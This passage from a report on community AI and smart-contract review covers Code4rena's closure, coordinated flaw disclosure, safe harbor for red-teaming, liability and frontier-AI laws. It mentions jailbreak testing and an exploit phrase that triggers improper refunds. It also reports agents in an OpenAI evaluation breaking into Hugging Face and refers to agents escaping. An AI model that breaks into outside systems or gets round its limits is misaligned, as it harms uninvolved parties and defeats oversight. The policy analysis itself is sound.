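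Code4rena planned to stop its service late in the second quarter of 2026 and to let contests and bounties already under way run to their end, according to bitbank's *Web3監査大手Code4rena、サービス終了発表*. TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* places the closure in a difficult period for blockchain finance. Several explanations for the two closures are possible:

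- **Customers had less money or less need.** Hats gave this reason, and the market conditions around Code4rena's closure fit it. Landsman and colleagues describe smart-contract audits as voluntary, so projects can cut them when income falls.
- **Contests earned too little.** Zellic, the security firm that bought Code4rena in 2024, had dropped platform fees "indefinitely". Under its standard terms, a sponsor also got back 96% of the prize pool if reviewers found no high- or medium-severity issue. The platform apparently kept little beyond a judging fee.
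- **The owner had other priorities.** Zellic also sells audits by its own staff. Tong, in *Why We Acquired Code4rena*, presented the purchase as good for customers, and there is no sign that Zellic bought a rival in order to close it. Ownership wouldn't explain what happened to Hats either.
- **AI tools replaced the crowd.** In early 2026, OpenAI and two partners released EVMbench, which tested AI agents on vulnerabilities from 40 Code4rena reviews. The security firm BlockSec then tried agents on 22 more recent attacks, and none succeeded in reproducing one, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*. BlockSec sells security services, and AI has moved on since then, as the third-place AI workflow in November's contest shows.

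A shortage of reviewers is an unlikely cause. Code4rena's site listed more than 10,409 registered reviewers and 449 completed audits, although many of those accounts were probably inactive. The format has also outlasted the platform that introduced it, as the well-attended contest of November 2026 shows.

Weak demand seems the best explanation because it fits both cases, but AI tools may have contributed to it. The sponsors of AI competitions are much richer than most blockchain projects, so the same slump won't necessarily affect them. But there are few of them, and a platform funded by four or five developers could lose its income if two lost interest.

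The 96% refund shows how payment terms can put pressure on judges. On a $100,000 pool, classifying the only serious finding as low instead of medium would have saved the sponsor $96,000. Code4rena had its own judges, which gave some protection.

### The developer's duty to respond

Usually only the developer can repair the model, whoever runs the review. In software security, researchers tell a company about a vulnerability privately and give it time to fix the problem before they go public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts this practice to flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities, such as bias.

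Their standard is the model card, which they would extend to set out the model's intended purpose and scope. The process then works as follows:

1. A reviewer submits examples of the model's behaviour and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the claim.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is in scope and breaks the stated intent. It can also ask for more data or object that the examples are unrepresentative.
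4. If the developer rejects the report, the reviewer can appeal to an independent panel.
5. If the panel upholds the report, the flaw gets official recognition and the developer is supposed to start work on it.

Suppose that, according to its card, the customer-service agent gives improper refunds in fewer than 1% of refund conversations. A reviewer submits 20 transcripts, all with improper refunds. The developer replies that they came from 5,000 attempts, a rate of only 0.4%. The panel could ask for a random sample of real conversations and examine it without showing customers' data to the reviewer. But if one simple phrase had produced all 20 refunds, the average rate would be irrelevant, because anyone who learned the phrase could use it every time. Cattell and colleagues make a similar distinction for spam filters, where a single missed email means little but an easy way to evade the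 filter matters.

The weak point is that the developer writes the card. If the card is vague, almost nothing counts as a flaw, and a developer could respond to criticism by promising less. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues propose bringing a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the developer intended. The panel could also recommend public disclosure of a harmful problem that the card doesn't cover.

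Cattell and colleagues planned the 2024 DEF CON challenge on OLMo as a pilot, with a panel of independent experts to settle disputes. The challenge led to at least one change in the model card, so the process can work with a cooperative developer. It gives little evidence of how the process would work with a company that expects a ruling to cost it money. The panel has no power to force a repair, and Cattell and colleagues suggest that outside audit panels that policymakers were already planning could take on the job. A contract signed before the review, binding the developer to the panel's decisions, would be stronger. Holding the prize money in escrow could also help, since the panel could release it without the developer's consent.

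### Protection for reviewers who act in good faith

Reviewers also have duties, and they need some assurance that a company won't punish them for carrying out those duties. Many safety tests, such as attempted jailbreaks, break the ordinary terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist repeatedly lost access while investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

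They proposed that companies make two commitments. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The main American laws at issue are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on getting around technical protections. In a technical safe harbor, the company also promises not to suspend the researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a transparent appeal and restore access after a mistaken suspension.

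In return, researchers would test only systems in scope, avoid damaging services or other people's data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law.

The dispute is mostly over who decides what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision at their own "sole discretion", which makes a promise to protect good-faith research much less reassuring to someone whose findings reflect badly on the company. Longpre and colleagues wanted either universities, non-profits or public bodies to approve researchers in advance, or independent reviewers to examine suspensions afterwards. The first option is easier for companies but could exclude people without an affiliation, unless the approving bodies deliberately include them.

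OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though the limits remained somewhat unclear. Since then, the larger developers have mostly given permission through specific programmes such as bounties. This protects people working within a programme's scope, but others can't be sure whether they are protected. Anthropic's bounty terms are also stricter on confidentiality than the 2024 proposal, under which confidentiality would normally expire.

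The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators who test their models and publish findings, if the evaluators meet conditions on privacy, public safety and responsible disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. This commitment is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it covers only evaluators of the most serious risks, not everyone who finds minor faults such as rude answers.

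A company can waive only its own legal claims. It can't protect a researcher from criminal charges, and some image tests could produce material that is illegal to create. It also can't promise anything on behalf of another company that a test damages.

### Missed flaws and accidents during testing

When a review misses a flaw, someone who suffers a loss may want compensation. BlockEden.xyz's *The Audit Contest Paradox*, a forum post, argues that a conventional audit comes with legal accountability and sometimes insurance, while pseudonymous contest reviewers have no liability. The difference is probably smaller in practice, since auditors' contracts commonly limit their liability. Still, a customer knows which firm signed the report. If a panel of anonymous token holders wrongly clears a model, there may be nobody to sue.

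TRUST's insurance fund wouldn't fill this gap. It is meant to cover disputes and slashing, not to compensate the victims of a missed flaw. The fund would receive $5,000 from $100,000 of fees, whereas the attack on Raft created about $6.7 million of unbacked tokens.

Individual reviewers should not be liable for flaws they miss. Few people would enter a competition with an average prize of a few hundred dollars if a missed flaw could bankrupt them. The developer should normally answer for a missed flaw, because it decided to release the product and earns money from it. The organiser should answer for the accuracy of its report. If the organiser reports that people tested the agent in Spanish when nobody did, it is at fault even if the Spanish version turns out to be safe.

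Accidents during testing can harm people who had nothing to do with the review. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which wasn't taking part and had no chance to agree to the risk. OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible because it ran the evaluation. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that allegation yet.

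Responsibility would be harder to assign in a community review. The developer supplies the agent, the organiser hosts it, and a reviewer gives the instruction that starts it, so each could blame the other two. Gray Swan's rule that a person must direct every agent makes it clear who should have been watching, but a student who entered for a $500 prize can't pay for the damage from a break-in at a large company.

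The rules should therefore specify in advance who will compensate outsiders. The organiser or the sponsor should pay for most accidents, since they choose the test environment and can buy insurance. A reviewer should be liable for deliberately attacking something out of scope or ignoring an agent that has plainly escaped. Someone also needs the authority to stop the test at once. A blockchain protocol is badly suited to this, because a token vote that takes two days is too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into another company's computers.

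### Whether community review would satisfy the law

Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate large developers, so the company behind the customer-service agent would probably be outside them. For a developer that they do cover, a community review could supply useful evidence but would rarely meet a legal duty by itself:

| Law or code | Main duties | What a community review could contribute |
|---|---|---|
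| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Evidence of outside testing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Commission annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Evidence for the auditor |
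| The EU's code of practice, for companies that sign it | Have qualified outside evaluators assess serious risks, with some exceptions | Possibly the evaluation itself, if the reviewers qualify |

SB 53 comes closest to recognising a community review, though it doesn't require one. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could include a competition in that summary. Findings from the competition would rarely have to be reported within 15 days, because that deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", meaning serious events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out doesn't count.

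The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, so they can't wait for a panel of volunteers to vote on whether one has happened. But reviewers could be the first to notice an incident, so the organiser needs a way to reach the developer's staff the same day.

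The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit covers the developer and not just one of its models, so an auditor would presumably need inside access that a crowd can't have. The auditor also has to be independent, which rules out the developer's own employees. A company that runs competitions might qualify if it hired people with the right skills, but it would have a conflict of interest if the same developer also paid for its contests. The most natural arrangement is for an auditor to read the safety report from a competition, check how the organiser ran the competition and decide how much weight the report deserves.

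The EU code is more specific about who may serve as an outside evaluator. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. These conditions don't require a single large firm, so a vetted group like the ones in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties might qualify if it did a proper evaluation and didn't just look for one jailbreak. An open competition with anonymous entrants almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because nobody could confirm the entrants' expertise or how they store what they learn.

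The code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after a real effort, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. An organiser with a list of vetted reviewers could answer such a call, which would make it harder for a developer to say that nobody suitable was available.
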